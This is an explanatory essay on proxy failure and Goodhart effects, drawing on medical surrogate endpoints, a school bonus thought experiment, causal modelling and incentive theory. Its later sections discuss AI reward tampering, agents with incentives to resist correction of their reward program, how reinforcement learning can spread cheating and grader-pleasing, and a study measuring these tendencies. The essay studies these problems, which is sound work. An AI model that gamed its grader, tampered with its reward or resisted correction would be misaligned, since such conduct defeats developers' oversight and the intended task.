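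### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of testing proxies by experiment. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) explains the standard criteria for a valid surrogate, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed. The surrogate must correlate with the clinical outcome, which is usually easy to verify. It must also fully capture the treatment's net effect on that outcome, which is harder to verify.

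Their best-known example is irregular heartbeats. People with these extra beats had nearly four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three new drugs suppressed the beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year came to take the drugs. When a trial finally counted deaths among heart attack survivors, 63 patients on either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group.

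Fleming and DeMets think the most important cause of surrogate failure is a treatment that affects the outcome by a path the surrogate misses. The heart drugs did suppress the extra beats, so the measurement was correct, but they probably also killed patients in some other way. A new route is nearly the reverse, because the extra path leads to the marker and bypasses the disease.

The brain cancer drug bevacizumab comes much closer. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, has leaky blood vessels. An injected contrast agent seeps out of them and makes the tumor bright on an MRI scan, and for decades doctors used the bright area to measure how active the tumor was. Bevacizumab blocks the growth of new vessels and makes existing ones less leaky, so the bright area can shrink almost at once without any real effect on the tumor. *Assessment of Glioblastoma Response in the Era of Bevacizumab*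 (Arevalo, Soto and colleagues, 2019) reports that this "pseudoresponse" can occur in up to 20 to 60 percent of patients who take the drug.

Two phase 3 trials found that adding bevacizumab to standard treatment for newly diagnosed patients didn't lengthen overall survival. Patients in the comparison groups could get the drug once their tumors grew, which may have hidden some benefit, and the drug does reduce swelling and slightly relieve symptoms. But the scans had suggested a much larger benefit. Whether this episode counts as a new route or as mistaken structure depends on which variable is the goal. If the goal is a less active tumor, the leakiness of the vessels is the bypass variable. If the goal is survival, the tumor is a shared cause of bright scans and early deaths, so the episode looks like mistaken structure. This dependence on the choice of goal matters for the objection that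 new routes reduce to the other two failures.

Bone density is a mixed case. Doctors estimate it from how much of an X-ray beam the bone absorbs. Strontium, once a common osteoporosis drug in Europe, replaces some of the calcium in bone and absorbs more X-rays. Marx, Rahimnejad Yazdi and colleagues (2020) report in *A review of the latest insights into the mechanism of action of strontium in bone* that 1 percent strontium makes the density reading about 10 percent too high. The drug may still do some good. Marx and colleagues describe strong trial evidence that it prevents fractures, while Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, consider its benefit for hip fractures questionable at best. Strontium resembles the school that both taught and drilled, but nobody knows exactly how much of the higher reading reflects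 a real improvement in bone.

Fluoride failed in a different way. In a four-year trial that Erviti and colleagues recount, it raised spine density by 8.2 percent compared with placebo, but patients taking it had about three times as many fractures outside the spine. A European safety review, *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, suggests that the denser bone was mechanically weaker. Correcting the density reading would not have revealed this.

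Despite these cases, the US Food and Drug Administration decided in December 2025 to accept hip bone density in place of fractures in trials of new osteoporosis drugs for postmenopausal women at risk of fracture. This could reduce trials from several thousand participants to around 500. The evidence came from a project that collected patient data from more than 50 randomized trials and found that drugs that raised density more tended to prevent more fractures. In effect, density had passed the lever trial for many different levers, which is much better evidence than passing it for one.

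Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD as a surrogate endpoint*, warns that this evidence covers only the kinds of drug in those trials, and that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence. In Fleming's account, for example, the link between cholesterol and survival looked well established for statins. Then a trial added torcetrapib, a drug with a different mechanism, to a statin. Patients' cholesterol readings improved, but more of them died, and the trial ended early.

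### Which remedy fits which failure

The simplest remedy for regime breakdown is to use the proxy only in the range where someone has checked it. The district could stop paying for scores above 45, or write harder questions and check the longer test against the individual assessment. For AI systems, Fronsdal similarly recommends taking the proxy less literally, for example by building in uncertainty about it and avoiding extrapolation.

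The remedy for mistaken structure is to run an experiment before introducing the reward. A small trial of free books would have saved the district from paying for them. A cap would only have limited the waste, and more honest counting would not have reduced it.

The remedy for a new route is to close it or protect the measurement. The district can vary the item formats, seal the answer sheets and have outsiders supervise the test. Glioblastoma researchers did something similar in 2010 when they published new criteria for judging scans. The criteria add a second type of image that can show tumor outside the bright area. They count a response as complete only if the bright area has been gone for at least four weeks and the patient is off steroids and clinically stable or improving. Arevalo and colleagues consider the new criteria an improvement but still far from perfect, because swelling can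 look the same as tumor on the second type of image.

Fronsdal knows of no great way to prevent tampering by AI agents. He thinks the best available methods change the causal structure so that the route no longer exists. He finds human approval of an agent's actions the most promising, but warns that it doesn't scale and that a hostile agent could probably exploit it.

A range limit sometimes helps with new routes as well. In the example with 20 extra hours, drill added two points an hour but required six hours of preparation. Raising a score from 50 to 60 takes 10 hours of teaching or 11 hours of preparation and drill, while raising it from 50 to 70 takes 20 hours of teaching or 16 of preparation and drill. The two methods take equally long at a score of 62. If the district stops paying at 60, a school that wants the full bonus in the least time will teach, but it would still choose drill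 if the cap were 70.

The limit works here because setting up the route takes a fixed amount of work, which a small gain doesn't justify. Once the school has collected the old papers, it can reach 60 with five hours of drilling or 10 of teaching, and no cap will make teaching quicker. Altering answer sheets is quick at any score. In both cases, a cap limits how many false points a school can earn but gives it no reason to earn real ones. The district also can't detect such a route by looking for extreme scores, because a 38 reached by drilling looks the same as any other 38.

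### Where the tests can mislead

Natural extremes may not be extreme enough for comparison. If no school averaged more than 42 before the bonus and some now average 48, the district has no unoptimized schools to compare them with. Top scorers are also somewhat less skilled than their scores suggest because of lucky guessing, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard such a gap as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Retesting the same pupils would show roughly how large this gap is, and only a larger one would point to a regime breakdown.

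A lever trial can invite gaming. Suppose schools know that the district will judge its trial of extra lessons by test scores, and some use the added hours for test drill. Scores might rise by nine points but reading skill by only one. The district could then conclude that teaching has little effect on reading, and so misdiagnose a new route as mistaken structure. It would reduce this risk by not paying schools for the trial's results and by checking what happens in the lessons.

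A treatment can also disturb the measurement without anyone intending it. Fleming and DeMets discuss a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, in which the surrogate was cancer found by biopsy. The drug changes the blood marker that doctors use to decide whom to biopsy. It also shrinks the prostate and alters its texture, which could affect how often a biopsy wrongly finds cancer. A difference in detected cancers between the trial's two groups could therefore come from the drug's effect on the biopsies rather than on the disease.

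The closed-route test is the most direct of the three, and researchers can run it most cleanly on AI systems, because they can train the same model once with a route open and once with it closed. If a gap remains after the district blocks drill, that doesn't prove regime breakdown or mistaken structure, because schools may have switched to altering answer sheets. Blocking drill can also close a gap caused by extreme scores, if drill had raised a school's scores into a range where the usual relation fails and lessons alone can't raise them that far. The district should therefore compare schools with similar scores before attributing the gap to the blocked route.

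Several failures can also occur at once, which Manheim and Garrabrant say is common. Suppose the gap is 12 points with drill allowed and 5 without it. If the effects of the causes add up and schools push equally hard both times, drill accounts for 7 points and something else for the other 5. The district would then need the natural-extremes test and the lever trial to identify the other cause, and it might need a second remedy.

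## Whether a new route is really a third source of failure

The three tests give different results for drill, a score ceiling and a bonus on books. These results don't settle whether drill is a separate kind of failure, because it could be a special case of mistaken structure or regime breakdown that happens to look different in tests.

### The case for reduction

Even before the district announced its bonus, schools could have drilled their pupils and staff could have altered answer sheets, so a complete causal model of the schools would have included these possibilities. The equation P = f(V) + h(B) + noise looks like part of that model. It holds both before and after the bonus, and the school only raised the value of B.

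Mateusz's 2025 post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defends a strict version of this view. It states that intervening on the nodes of a causal diagram cannot change the diagram's structure. An intervention may appear to break the structure, but only because the diagram omitted a third variable that the effect of one variable on another depended on.

The same reasoning covers routes that weaken the link between skill and scores. If staff give every pupil 78, skill no longer affects the score, so the arrow between them vanishes. In the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's framework, causes work in sets, and each cause in a set needs the others to produce the effect. Skill produces points only in combination with honest marking, which the district left off its diagram because marking had always been honest. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between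 transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) points out that intervening on such an omitted partner changes the strength of an arrow that is on the diagram. On this account, the vanishing arrow reflects a change in an omitted variable rather than in the causal structure.

This leaves two ways to classify drill. If the district's model had no B, it omitted a cause, so its structure was wrong. If the model had B but the district had only seen B₀, the district extrapolated beyond its data, which is regime breakdown. A score of 38 is ordinary, but on a plot of every school by skill and hours of drill, the schools from before the bonus all lie on one line and the drilled school lies far from it.

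Existing categories also seem to leave no room for a third kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant treat their simple cobra effect as a form of causal failure. If an extra cause that nobody manipulates varies differently from the errors the regulator expected, they place it under extremal failure.

### Two kinds of omission

Much of this argument depends on the word "omitted". Every causal model omits something, as the model of the gas grill omitted oxygen. If leaving out a constant cause makes a model mistaken, then all models are mistaken, and the label doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

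The omissions in the two school examples also affect the district's beliefs differently. Children in homes with 80 more books had 12 more points of skill, so the district would have credited each book with 0.15 points. The true figure was zero, so the estimate was wrong from the start, and comparing homes with equally keen parents could have exposed the error. In the drill example, the district believed that each point of skill adds one point to the score, which was true both before and after the bonus.

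Someone who favors reduction can reply that mistaken structure has two subtypes, one for omitted shared causes and one for omitted constants. That is fair, but anyone who says it concedes most of what was in dispute, because the subtypes would still need different tests and remedies. Whether to call drill a third kind or a subtype would be a choice of label.

Treating the new route as a case of regime breakdown works better, provided B is already on the district's list of variables. The district could then limit format practice to the amount it had seen before, just as it might stop paying for scores above 45. If B is not on the list, nothing the district measures looks unusual. A score of 38 gives no warning that it may be unreliable, whereas a wind gauge reading close to the maximum gives some.

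### Interventions that alter the structure

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem in cases that involve no proxy. In the textbook case, which *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* calls an "ideal" intervention, the experimenter changes only the intended variable. Policies rarely change only that variable. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls interventions that change the causal mechanism itself "structure-altering", according to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of his book on extrapolation.

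Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's main example, from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both landowners and land-poor laborers did better. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found that renting combine harvesters suited them better than hiring field hands, so the laborers lost wages. The machines also undermined the wealthy farmers' customs of holding feasts for the whole village, paying harvest bonuses and making allowances for tenants after poor harvests, which the farmers had kept up partly to be sure of finding workers later.

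An official who studied the village beforehand might have correctly concluded that larger harvests brought laborers more paid work. Trott distinguishes this case from simpler unintended consequences, in which a planner misunderstands the system. A planner who correctly understands the system before a structure-altering intervention can still be wrong about what follows, because the intervention changes the system.

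A reductionist can still describe the village case without a third kind of failure. Combine harvesters presumably existed before the irrigation project, and landowners would have rented them whenever the time between crops was short enough. A model that included that time and the cost of machines could have predicted the result. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ in whether the model treats the old harvest calendar as a variable or as fixed.

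The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Econometric models contain people's decision rules, such as how much they save at a given income. Those rules depend partly on government policy, so a new policy can change the equations economists use to evaluate it. Russo notes that such a model may forecast well in the short term but fail to predict a policy's effects. The usual example is the historical relation between inflation and unemployment, which economists mistook for a stable trade-off that governments could exploit.

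Lucas was concerned with the difference between the true structure before a policy and the true structure after it, not with errors in estimating the old one. This supports the idea that a correct model can fail because somebody acts on it. However, economists responded by trying to model the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, hoping these would stay the same when policy changed. That is the reductionist's program. For the district, it would mean writing down what schools want and what each of their possible actions would require of them, and those actions would have to include drill.

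### Two ways to write the same change

A formal definition of structural change exists, but it doesn't decide the matter either. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, start from a graph G, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and a set of parameters Θ. The parameters give the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of its direct causes, which are called its parents. A parametric intervention replaces some of the numbers in Θ and leaves the arrows alone. A structural intervention gives one or more variables a new set of parents, which produces a new graph and requires new parameters to go with it:

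(G, Θ) → (G′, Θ′)

In the school example, the parents of P change from {V} to {V, B}.

Wang and colleagues study how badly a decision rule could perform after such changes. In one of their examples, an insurer offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. Taking the class may have been a sign of caution, but once it earns a discount, more risk-seeking drivers sign up. The arrow from risk aversion to the class can stay in the causal graph while the parameters of that relationship change.

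Other definitions are just as permissive. In *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023), an intervention can turn one causal model into any other with the same variables. In an example from *General Identification of Dynamic Treatment Regimes Under Interference* (2020), a political candidate adopts a new strategy for responding to a competitor's characteristics, which adds an arrow to the graph. Mateusz's claim that interventions can't change a diagram is therefore true only of interventions that set variables to fixed values. A footnote to the post mentions the broader kinds but sets them aside for simplicity.

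Still, the definition helps the other side less than it might seem to. In Wang and colleagues' version, a variable's new parents must come from the variables already in the model. If nobody has listed B, no structural intervention can draw an arrow from it. Their guarantees also cover only the interventions that the modeler considers plausible. A district using this method could protect itself against drill, or any other trick, only if it had thought of it beforehand.

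We can also describe a structural change without changing the graph. Daniel Malinsky, who works on causal inference, proposes treating structural features as parameters of a model. A policy that changes one of these features is then a moderator, a variable that alters the effect of other variables, and it switches from off to on when the policy takes effect.

The school with 20 extra hours, which had to spend six of them preparing its drill, shows how this works. Let D be 1 if the drill materials exist and 0 if they don't:

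P = V + 2 × D × B + noise

While D is 0, hours of drill add nothing, and the district's original equation, P = V + noise, is correct for every value of B. Once D is 1, the school's 14 hours of drill add 28 points. *Intervention Generalization* (2023) uses a similar convention, in which an intervention variable is 0 when nobody is manipulating anything.

A reductionist will say that this equation held throughout and the district left out D. A defender of the third kind will say that D determines whether B affects the score at all, so switching D on is a change in causal structure. I see no way to decide between them using the algebra, since both descriptions imply the same scores.

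Malinsky claims only that someone can always write such an expanded system. He doesn't assume that its variables have a joint probability distribution once they include the policy. A district that wrote down D before anyone had made drill materials would have had no data on what happens when D is 1.

### Whether every failure involves a mistake

Mateusz's post is based on the principle that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree, writing that causal failure can occur without uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the relationships, because the regulator's own action can produce it. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.

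This passage supports a third kind of failure less than it first appears to. A few paragraphs later, Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal failures to mistaken or missing understanding of causal effects, or to "simple lack of foresight." A regulator who forgot that windmills slow the wind misunderstood something, even if every relationship in the original model was correct.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Mateusz counts a case as a failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the person who intervened would have chosen differently had they known. Manheim and Garrabrant count any case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapse as a Goodhart effect. Suppose the district expects one school in 20 to alter answer sheets, and it pays the bonus anyway because guarding every test would cost too much. If exactly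 that many cheat, the scores at those schools no longer track skill, but the district has made no mistake. This can be a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but it is not a failure by Mateusz's.

It also matters who is mistaken. Mateusz describes a single agent who learns a causal diagram, acts on it and gets an unexpected result. Under a bonus, the district sets the reward and the schools choose the actions. A school that drills its pupils may understand the system perfectly. The district is wrong about what schools are able and willing to do, and it can be wrong about this even if it is right about how skill produces scores. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* makes a similar distinction, saying that a mistaken causal structure can lead to regressional or extremal failure, but that this is not causal Goodhart.

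The rest of Mateusz's typology preserves the distinction. It sorts failures by which part of the agent's diagram was wrong: its structure (the variables and arrows), its functions (the equations) or its randomness (the distribution of the noise). It also sorts them by why that part was wrong. In a learning failure, the diagram was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right at first but out of date by the time the agent acted. In a non-interference failure, it would have stayed right if the agent's intervention hadn't had effects through "invisible side channels."

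| School example | Part of the diagram that was wrong | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Books at home | Structure | Learning failure |
| Score ceiling | Function | Learning failure |
| Drill | Structure | Non-interference failure |

The ceiling could also count as a transfer failure if the district had the right equation for its original schools and then applied it to much stronger ones. Either way, a typology that treats every failure as a mistake still puts the three examples in different categories.

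It is less clear about drill when it translates Garrabrant's older categories. It describes adversarial failure as a change in the environment between learning and acting, which would make drill a transfer failure. It describes regressional failure as a case where the intervention affects the measure both directly and through the target, and a bonus that raises scores through both drill and teaching has the same diagram. Drill could therefore fit in three places in the typology, so the fact that it fits an existing scheme is poor evidence that it reduces to something else.

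### Dormant and built routes

New routes differ in how much of them existed before the optimizer acted. A dormant route, such as answer sheets in an unlocked cupboard, is already in place and lacks only a reason for someone to use it. A built route needs something the optimizer must first make, such as a book of drill exercises or a script that makes a faulty program pass its tests.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes in *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010). When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the wiring that connects the thermostat to the furnace, or the electrician who installed it. Staff who alter answer sheets supply only a triggering cause, while staff who write a drill book and then use it supply both kinds.

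Recent work on causal graphs offers a more formal version. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) distinguishes several graphs for a single system, depending on the context and on what data from that context can show. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) contrasts a descriptive graph, which reflects the observations available in a context, with a physical graph, which reflects changes in the mechanisms. Both can differ from the union graph, which combines the arrows from all contexts.

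In the school example, the descriptive graph had no arrow from format practice to scores before the bonus, because practice never varied. The physical graph already had the arrow if the route was dormant, but lacked it if practice could have no effect until somebody made the materials. The union graph contains the arrow in both cases, so the reductionist can appeal to that graph, but only someone who already knows about the route can draw it.

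The difference affects what the district could have learned in advance. To measure a dormant route, it could have asked a few classes to practice the item formats for a month before it offered any bonus, then compared their scores with their skill. To measure a built route, it would first have had to build one, for example by hiring someone to write the most effective drill book they could. The result would have applied to that book, but not necessarily to a better one that a school wrote later.

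A reductionist can answer that the drill book was only a new arrangement of paper, ink and old tests that already existed. This is true, but the complete model would then need a variable for every arrangement of materials that might affect a score, including books nobody has written, so nobody could use it to choose a proxy.

The line between dormant and built routes isn't sharp. Altering an answer sheet takes an eraser and perhaps a copied key, while a drill book may be just a stack of photocopies. The six hours of preparation in the school example fall somewhere in between. The more an optimizer has to make, the less the district could have learned about the route by studying its schools beforehand.

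### Relative to a model and a goal

The case for reduction holds for a complete model, since anyone who knows about a route can add it as a variable. But the district's actual model may still have been right about everything it contained. Whether drill is a new route therefore depends on which model the district was using and when.

Suppose the district discovers the drill, measures its effect and adds B to its equation. If schools drill again the next year, their conduct is the same, but the route is now known and its effect has been estimated. The district may still decide that it can't afford to stop them, but it can avoid mistaking the extra points for skill.

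The classification also depends on the goal. Bevacizumab is a case of a new route if doctors want a less active tumor, but it looks like mistaken structure if they want longer survival. The classification still isn't arbitrary, because once someone has specified the goal, the variables and the date, the results of the three tests depend on the schools or the patients, not on how the case is described.

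The reductionist is often close to right about dormant routes, in practice as well as in principle. A district that left answer sheets in an unlocked cupboard could have listed tampering as a possible cause and checked for it, so failing to do so was an ordinary omission. Advice to complete the model is much less useful for a built route, because the missing variable may describe something that doesn't exist yet. In that case, the district would do better to protect the measurement and keep checking skill in a way that schools have no reason to influence.

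## Why stronger optimization opens routes that weaker optimization leaves closed

Building a new route takes work before the route raises the proxy at all, so an optimizer with little effort to spend may not build it, even if it would raise the proxy a lot later. The example of the school that needed six hours of preparation before it could drill its pupils is simple enough to solve exactly.

### The threshold

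Let honest effort raise the proxy by a points an hour. A new route raises it by b points an hour, where b is greater than a, but only after F hours of preparation. An optimizer with E hours can earn aE points honestly or b(E − F) points by the route. The route earns more when

E > bF / (b − a)

For the school, a = 1, b = 2 and F = 6, so the threshold is 12 hours. As in the 20-hour example, splitting the time is never better than spending all of it on one route.

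| Extra hours | What the school does | Skill | Score | Average skill if preparation times vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Teaches | 54 | 54 | 54.0 |
| 8 | Teaches | 58 | 58 | 56.0 |
| 11 | Teaches | 61 | 61 | 56.2 |
| 13 | Drills | 50 | 64 | 55.7 |
| 16 | Drills | 50 | 70 | 54.0 |
| 20 | Drills | 50 | 78 | 50.0 |

When the school has slightly less than 12 hours, it teaches, and skill and score both reach almost 62. With slightly more, it drills instead, so skill stays at 50 but the score is still about 62. The score doesn't jump at the threshold, but it then rises by two points for each extra hour instead of one, which a district would probably welcome.

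The last column describes a district whose schools' preparation times are spread evenly between 2 and 10 hours, so their thresholds run from 4 to 20 hours. Each school switches abruptly, but average skill rises smoothly, peaks at 10 hours and then declines. Regime breakdown can produce a similar curve, as in the model where harder search first improves the goal and then drives it back near zero. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence about which failure is occurring.

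An optimizer can cross the threshold without spending more hours if preparation takes less time. If ten schools share one collection of old papers, each spends 0.6 hours on preparation and the threshold falls to 1.2 hours. Software makes sharing easy, since a script that exploits a flaw in one testing program will work wherever the flaw occurs. A more capable AI system may also find the flaw sooner, which lowers F, or exploit it more fully, which raises b. The threshold also depends heavily on drill's advantage over honest work. If drill earned only 1.1 points an hour, a school preparing alone would need more than 66 hours for drill to earn more than honest work.

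Gains by the intended route also tend to get harder. If each hour of teaching after the tenth adds only half a point, the threshold drops from 12 hours to about 11 hours and 20 minutes, even though drill is no more effective than before.

### Why small trials mislead

If a district gave schools 10 extra hours and a bonus, they would teach, and skill and score would both rise from 50 to 60. The district might reasonably forecast that 20 hours would bring both to 70. Instead, the score would reach 78 and skill would stay at 50. A district that looked only at scores would have no reason to worry, because they would beat the forecast.

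Running several small trials wouldn't help. Trials with 2, 5 and 11 hours would all give points on the same straight line, and because no school drilled in any of them, the results would contain no information about b or F. If the test had a ceiling, the district might at least notice scores bunching near 50 before the relation failed completely.

These calculations fix the number of hours, but a larger bonus usually makes people work harder as well. Suppose each point earns the school a bonus of w, and working E hours costs it E²/2 in the same units. The school then does best to work w hours if it teaches and 2w hours if it drills. The net payoffs are w²/2 for teaching and 2w² − 12w for drill, which are equal at w = 8. Just below that bonus, the school teaches for 8 hours and its pupils reach 58 in both skill and score. Just above it, the school works 16 hours, spends 10 of them on drill,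 and reports a score of 70 with skill at only 50. This time the score jumps by 12 points, and the district would probably conclude that the bonus was now large enough to motivate its teachers.

### Incentives when only some work counts

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect fostering curiosity and creative thinking.

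In the version with two tasks, the employer can measure only the first. Let B₁ and B₂ be what an extra unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and let C be the employee's cost of effort. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder by itself. The employee dislikes risk to degree r, and the measurement has noise with variance σ². The best bonus rate for the measured task is

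α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus is smaller when the measurement is noisy, because a noisy bonus exposes the employee to luck. It is also smaller when the bonus displaces valuable unmeasured work. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the gain and loss cancel and the employer should pay no bonus. This result assumes that people will put some effort into both tasks without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also show that an employer can sometimes do better by restricting the competing activity than by paying more for the main one.

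In the school example, teaching and drill both raise the same score, which fits another model more closely. George Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes each action by two numbers: how much it adds to the goal and how much it adds to the proxy. For teaching and drill in that order, the goal's numbers are f = (1, 0) and the proxy's are g = (1, 2). Baker measures distortion by the angle θ between these two lists, treated as arrows:

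cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| |g|) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45

A value of 1 means that the bonus rewards the same mix of effort that helps the goal, and a value of 0 means that paying for the proxy does nothing for the goal. If the cost of each kind of effort is half its square and everyone is risk-neutral, the best possible bonus on the proxy gives the district a fraction cos²θ of the net benefit it could get by paying for skill directly. In this example, that fraction is 20 percent.

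The angle depends on which actions are available. Before the school has any drill materials, an hour of drill adds nothing to the score, so g is (1, 0) and the cosine is 1. After six hours of preparation, the cosine is 0.45. A district that estimated the angle from a small trial would have concluded that the measure was perfect. Neither Baker's model nor the basic version of Holmström and Milgrom's requires preparation before an action can affect the measure. In both, distortion grows smoothly as the bonus rises, and the person who sets the bonus already knows every action it might encourage.

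### Reading an agent's incentives from a diagram

Designers can sometimes identify a dangerous incentive without knowing a, b or F. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this with causal graphs that include an agent's decisions and aims. In the usual notation, squares are decisions, diamonds are quantities the agent maximizes, and circles are all other variables. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

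They prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if, after removing any dotted arrows that carry no useful information, a path of arrows leads from that variable to a quantity the agent maximizes. This criterion concerns whether control would be valuable, not whether the agent has it. If pupils score worse in hot weather, a school would gain from controlling the weather, even though it can't.

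Later work on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues therefore adds a second condition. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. On the diagram, the variable must lie on a path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to get better information. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

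Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to separate two kinds of tampering. In the first, an agent tampers with the reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a number) or with the feedback that trains it. Their examples of this include an experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centers, and became so addicted that they forgot to eat. In the second, the agent leaves the program intact and feeds it false information, as with the self-driving car whose GPS bug made it appear to have arrived.

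Their running example is a grid with one diamond and three rocks, which an agent can push around. The agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock. If the grid also had a switch that made the program award a point for each rock, an agent that flipped it and pushed everything into the goal area would earn 4 points, while pushing in only the diamond would earn 1. The diagram below compares the switch-flipping agent with a safer design.

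```
Ordinary agent
  action → objects in goal area → reward
  action → later reward program → reward

Agent that plans with its present program
  action → objects in goal area → planned reward
  action → later reward program
```

In the second design, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, the agent predicts where the objects will end up and scores that outcome with its current program. Flipping the switch and pushing everything into the goal area scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent has no reason to do it. Flipping the switch can still change the later program, but the diagram has no arrow from that program to the planned reward. As long as the diagram is correct, making the agent stronger or the switch easier to reach doesn't give the agent a reason to flip it.

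The design works only if the agent can predict the results of its actions well enough to score them in advance. Planning many steps ahead also restores a causal path from the agent's program to the objects in the goal area, because the later program would guide the agent's later actions. If the designers decide that they want rocks after all, an agent planning with the old program has a reason to prevent them from correcting it. They can remove that reason by making the agent plan as if its program will never change, but it may then start work that it will have to undo after a correction.

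The design also doesn't help with the GPS bug, because the present program would still receive the wrong location. One remedy for this kind of tampering is to score the agent's best estimate of the car's location instead of the raw reading, but designers must then find that estimate inside the agent's model of the world. The agent could also still exploit a program that was badly written from the start.

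### How training finds a route

The school compares teaching and drill before choosing. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The system can therefore come to favor a route without anyone comparing it with the alternatives, as long as it tries the route occasionally and gets more reward when it does.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When offspring copy their parents exactly, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In the paper's simulated training run, traits positively correlated with reward become more common and negatively correlated traits become rarer. A trait that no action displays can't change, even if it would earn a high reward.

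More training can therefore open routes in a second way, besides supplying the fixed effort they require. Suppose training copies each attempt in proportion to its reward, and cheating gets twice the reward of honest work. If 1 percent of attempts cheat at first, more than half do after seven rounds. If only one in a million cheats at first, it takes 20 rounds for cheating to pass half. A longer run also makes more attempts, so it is more likely to include a first instance of cheating. If a system finds a flaw once in a thousand attempts on average, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding it within 100 attempts and about a 99 percent chance within 5,000.

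Training may strengthen either a narrow habit or a more general motivation. Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model* describes a narrow habit as a circuit that makes an AI system more likely to grab trash when trash is near. Training strengthens this circuit if grabbing trash earns reward. A reward-seeking motivation instead favors whatever action the system expects to earn a high reward, so it can lead the system to new flaws beyond the one a narrow habit can exploit.

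Varied training may favor general reward seeking over task-specific tricks, because reward seeking works on every task and a trick works on only one kind. Suppose a training run has 600 steps, divided equally among its environments (the simulated tasks the system practices on). Learning a trick specific to one environment takes 50 steps there. Learning to work out what the grader, which scores the system's work, rewards takes 300 steps, but steps in every environment count toward it. With 5 environments, each gets 120 steps, and the system has learned a trick for every one of them after 250 steps in total, before the 300 steps needed to learn what the grader rewards. With 20 environments, each gets only 30 steps, so the system never learns any of the tricks, but it still learns to work out what the grader rewards halfway through the run.

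*Physics of RL* makes the same argument with a toy model. In the model, reward seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting tendency requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor for reward seeking to dominate. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real systems, not a measurement.

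To test such arguments, researchers need to measure how strongly training favors a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common. The debate about these pressures has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

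A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and measured the effect on their behavior (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). This is an intervention on a belief, just as pushing a barometer needle by hand is an intervention on the needle.

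Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. In an early test, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

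The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than early ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users, developers and European law against one another. More training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

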